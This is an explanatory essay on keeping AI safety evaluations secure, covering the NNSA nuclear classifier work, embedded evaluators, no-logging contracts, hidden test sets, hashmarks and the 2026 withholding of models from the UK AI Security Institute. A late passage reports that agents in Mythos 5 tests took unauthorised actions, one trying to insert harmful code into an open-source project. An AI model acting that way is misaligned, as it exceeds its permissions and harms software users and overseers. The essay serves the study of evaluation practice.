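Questions about nuclear weapons are the clearest case of test material that an evaluator can't show to a lab. The US National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether it would reveal dangerous information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

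The arrangement resembles escrow, with the tests run inside the government's secure environment. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says that NNSA staff attacked Claude models there for a year. This shows that a lab and an agency with classified knowledge can run a long series of open-ended tests without MPC. But the paper doesn't say who controlled the weights, so it isn't evidence that a lab will hand its model to a government.

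The next stage was harder because Anthropic wanted to use what NNSA had learned to build a classifier that would detect dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. NNSA couldn't share its classified knowledge, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share. Anthropic then used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA to check.

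The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Those figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and with no false alarms among 80, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%. In real use, the classifier did raise false alarms, for example on conversations about news from the Middle East.

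Artificial questions kept both sides' secrets safe at very little cost, but they may not resemble the real questions. A lab could do well on them and still fail on a question that depends on something only NNSA knows, so the agency would still need its secure room to check the finished system.

### Evaluators inside the lab

A law could place evaluators inside AI companies, so that the model doesn't have to be sent to them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would do this with government evaluators, the publication Transformer reported in December 2026. A month earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed putting evaluators inside labs.

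The weights are safest this way, because they stay on the lab's own systems. The evaluators can also find out things they could not learn from a sealed test, such as which versions of a model the lab has trained and what its staff worry about. They can see whether the model under test is the one the lab is about to release.

The questions are less safe, because the lab can log any that an evaluator types into its systems, just as it could through an API. To run a hidden test, embedded evaluators would need a machine that only they controlled, or an enclave on the lab's premises.

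Independence is also hard to maintain. Evaluators who work beside a lab's engineers every day may come to share their assumptions, and they depend on those engineers for explanations and working access. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, but each new one would need time to learn the systems. Access required by law would be more secure than access by invitation, because the lab couldn't withdraw it after an unwelcome finding.

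### Contracts, fresh questions and hashed answers

An evaluator may need only a simpler arrangement. Four such arrangements either leave the weights with the lab or test only models whose owners are willing to submit them.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No-logging contract | The questions, if the lab keeps its word | The lab can still read them during the test |
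| Separate hidden sets | The set reserved for offline models | The set sent to closed models |
| Regularly replaced questions | The fairness of a question's first use | Its later use, and any hazardous content |
| Hashmarks | Answers that are hard to guess | The questions, and answers that are easy to guess |

Under a **no-logging contract**, the lab agrees to process the questions without storing them or training on them. This costs almost nothing, doesn't slow the evaluation and gives the lab's staff a clear instruction, which may be enough to prevent most accidental contamination. A written promise with a penalty is also stronger than the verbal one that covered FrontierMath. But the evaluator can't see the lab's servers. *How to Prevent Cheating in AI Tests*, which Millet wrote for Mithril Security, a seller of enclave software, points out that the evaluator also can't be sure which version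 of the model answered. The contract would be easier to enforce if it let an independent auditor inspect the lab's storage settings and deletion records.

The evaluator can also test whether the lab trained on the prompts. It could put an invented fact in each of 20 prompts, such as the home port of a ship that never existed, and later give the lab's next model a four-option multiple-choice question about each fact. A model that wasn't trained on the prompts would get about five right by chance, and the probability of it getting 15 or more is about four in a million. A low score would prove little, because a model may not retain a fact that appeared only once in its training data, and the lab's staff could have read the prompts without training on them.

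ARC Prize keeps separate hidden puzzle sets and sends closed models only the semi-private one. Competition entries tested on the fully private set run on Kaggle without internet access, which makes those puzzles hard to leak. A leak from the semi-private set therefore doesn't spoil the competition.

A lab would have to upload its weights to have a proprietary model tested on the private set, so ARC Prize can't run the most obvious check for a leak, which is to compare the same closed model's scores on the private and semi-private sets. It can run offline models on both to find out whether the sets are equally hard. But if a closed model then does unusually well on the semi-private set, nobody can tell from the score whether it is a better model or has seen the puzzles.

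**Regularly replaced questions.** If an evaluator uses each question only once, it doesn't matter whether the lab keeps it. But writing and checking new questions takes a lot of work. If each question needed as many expert reviews as in SWE-bench Verified, producing ten separate 500-question tests a year would take about 51,000 reviews. The evaluator could save work by giving several labs' models the same test on the same day, before any lab could train on the questions, but labs release their models at different times.

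Computer-generated variants are cheaper. A program can change the numbers in a problem or the layout of a simulated network as often as the evaluator likes. But the lab can still learn the pattern behind the variants, and its model may then do well on such questions without being any better at the underlying skill. Replacing questions also doesn't help when the questions themselves are hazardous, because the lab still reads every one.

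**Hashmarks.** Paul Bricman proposed this method in 2023 for sensitive subjects such as bioterrorism. The evaluator publishes the questions but replaces each answer with a hash of it. To prevent anyone from preparing one table of hashes that works for every question, the evaluator hashes each answer together with its question:

$$h = H(\text{question},\ \text{answer})$$

A lab runs the model on its own computers, hashes the model's answer the same way and checks whether the result matches $h$. Neither side has to send the other anything secret, and someone who reads the published file doesn't learn how to make a weapon.

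How well a hash protects an answer depends on how many answers are plausible. Suppose the answer is one of a million chemical names and the evaluator uses a deliberately slow hash that takes one second to compute on one processor core. Trying every name would take about 12 days on one core, or 17 minutes on 1,000. Trying all four options of a multiple-choice question would take four seconds on one core. Someone looking for dangerous knowledge could also use the hash to confirm a guess, which they couldn't do if the evaluator simply kept the answers secret.

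The format also rules out many safety tests. A hash of "sodium chloride" doesn't match a hash of "NaCl", so the two sides need strict rules for writing answers, and free-text answers won't work. Since the questions are public, a lab can hire experts to answer them, test its model as often as it likes and report only the best score. Hashmarks hides dangerous answers from the public, but it doesn't provide a held-out test set.

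### Is secrecy what keeps evaluators out?

All these arrangements assume that labs and evaluators would do more testing if their secrets were safer. Hurel and colleagues give some support for this, arguing that fear of theft and leaks makes developers cautious about access and that the lack of agreed standards makes the problem worse. They rate the risk of model theft as medium when outsiders can only send prompts and high when they can read the model's internals.

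The study draws on three workshops, contributions from 39 experts, public incidents and earlier research. It is good evidence of what people in the field worry about, but it doesn't measure how often labs refused access for security reasons. Google supported the work, and the study leaves out government evaluators.

Some of its recommended controls, such as logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions and checking their queries for suspicious patterns, would also make a double-blind test harder. A lab that does this itself will normally see the questions. The list includes secure enclaves, but mainly to protect the model, and it contains no matching duty for labs to delete an evaluator's prompts. The two sides could have a custodian or a program inside an enclave do the monitoring instead.

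Events in September 2026 suggest that secrecy is only part of the explanation. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute. Comparable American organisations did get access, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

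A lack of trust between the two organisations doesn't easily explain the decision, because the institute had tested the previous version, Mythos 5, even though the US government had restricted that model too (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). But in 10 of the 122 runs in those tests, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the provider's cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some outside cyber evaluations.

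A different reason emerged later that month. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report described in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models released on 22 September. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that it withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. It said at the time that it was working with the US government to widen access.

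The official's reason is that a model good at finding software flaws could show British testers how to break into American systems that nobody had yet repaired. This risk has little to do with stolen weights or leaked test questions. A sealed test could ease the concern if it released only totals, because the testers would learn how many flaws the model found but not how to exploit them. Running the agents on a machine with no outside connection would also have prevented the attempt on the open-source project. But the institute's red-teamers need to read the model's answers, and the US government would have wanted to withhold them.

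By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal let the labs share their models again without any change in how they or the institute protected their secrets, but it didn't require them to share anything. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has no legal power to demand a model and relies on the labs' goodwill.
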